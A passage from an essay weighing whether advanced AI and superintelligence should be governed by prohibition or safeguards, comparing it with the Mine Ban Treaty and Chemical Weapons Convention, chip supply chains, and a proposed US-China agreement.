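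Most of these factors point towards required safeguards rather than a prohibition. But past weapons are a weaker guide to AI than to another weapon, and the differences between AI and weapons don't all favour the same option.

A broad ban on AI would sacrifice far more civilian benefits than a ban on landmines. Farmers lose nothing when an army gives up mines, but a ban on better general models would affect hospitals, laboratories and ordinary businesses. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts chemicals according to their purpose. That approach works poorly for general models because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can use the same one.

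Private companies build the leading AI models. Governments bought nearly all factory-made mines, so a government that signed the ban could simply stop buying them. To restrict advanced AI, it would have to restrain companies that lobby, compete for investors and know more about the technology than its officials do. But companies are easier to control than a foreign army, and a state can fine or close them without a treaty.

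Harm from mines comes from many small failures. Each mine that stays live too long might kill or injure a few people, but deminers can count such mines, compare the total with the manufacturer's claim and press for a stricter rule. The worst AI failure might happen once and leave no chance to correct the standard, so a failure rate that would be excellent for a mine could be intolerable for a superintelligence. If safeguards reduced the risk of such a catastrophe to 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

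This is the best argument for a prohibition, but nobody has measured the risk. Scher and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are informed opinions about something that has never happened, whereas governments that banned mines knew roughly how many people mines were injuring.

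The concentrated supply of chips makes a ban on advanced AI more practical than the history of weapons control would suggest. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. By contrast, dozens of countries could make landmines, and armed groups still make them from fertiliser and scrap. But chips that buyers already own can keep working for years, and China is building its own chip industry, so this advantage will probably shrink.

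A ban on superintelligence also depends far more on the leading states joining than the mine ban did. When a country gives up mines, people on its land become safer even if Russia keeps laying them elsewhere. If every country but one stopped work on superintelligence, that country could still endanger everyone, and the others would only have gained time. The Mine Ban Treaty could enter into force once any 40 states had ratified it. MIRI's agreement could begin with only the United States and China, but it would need both.
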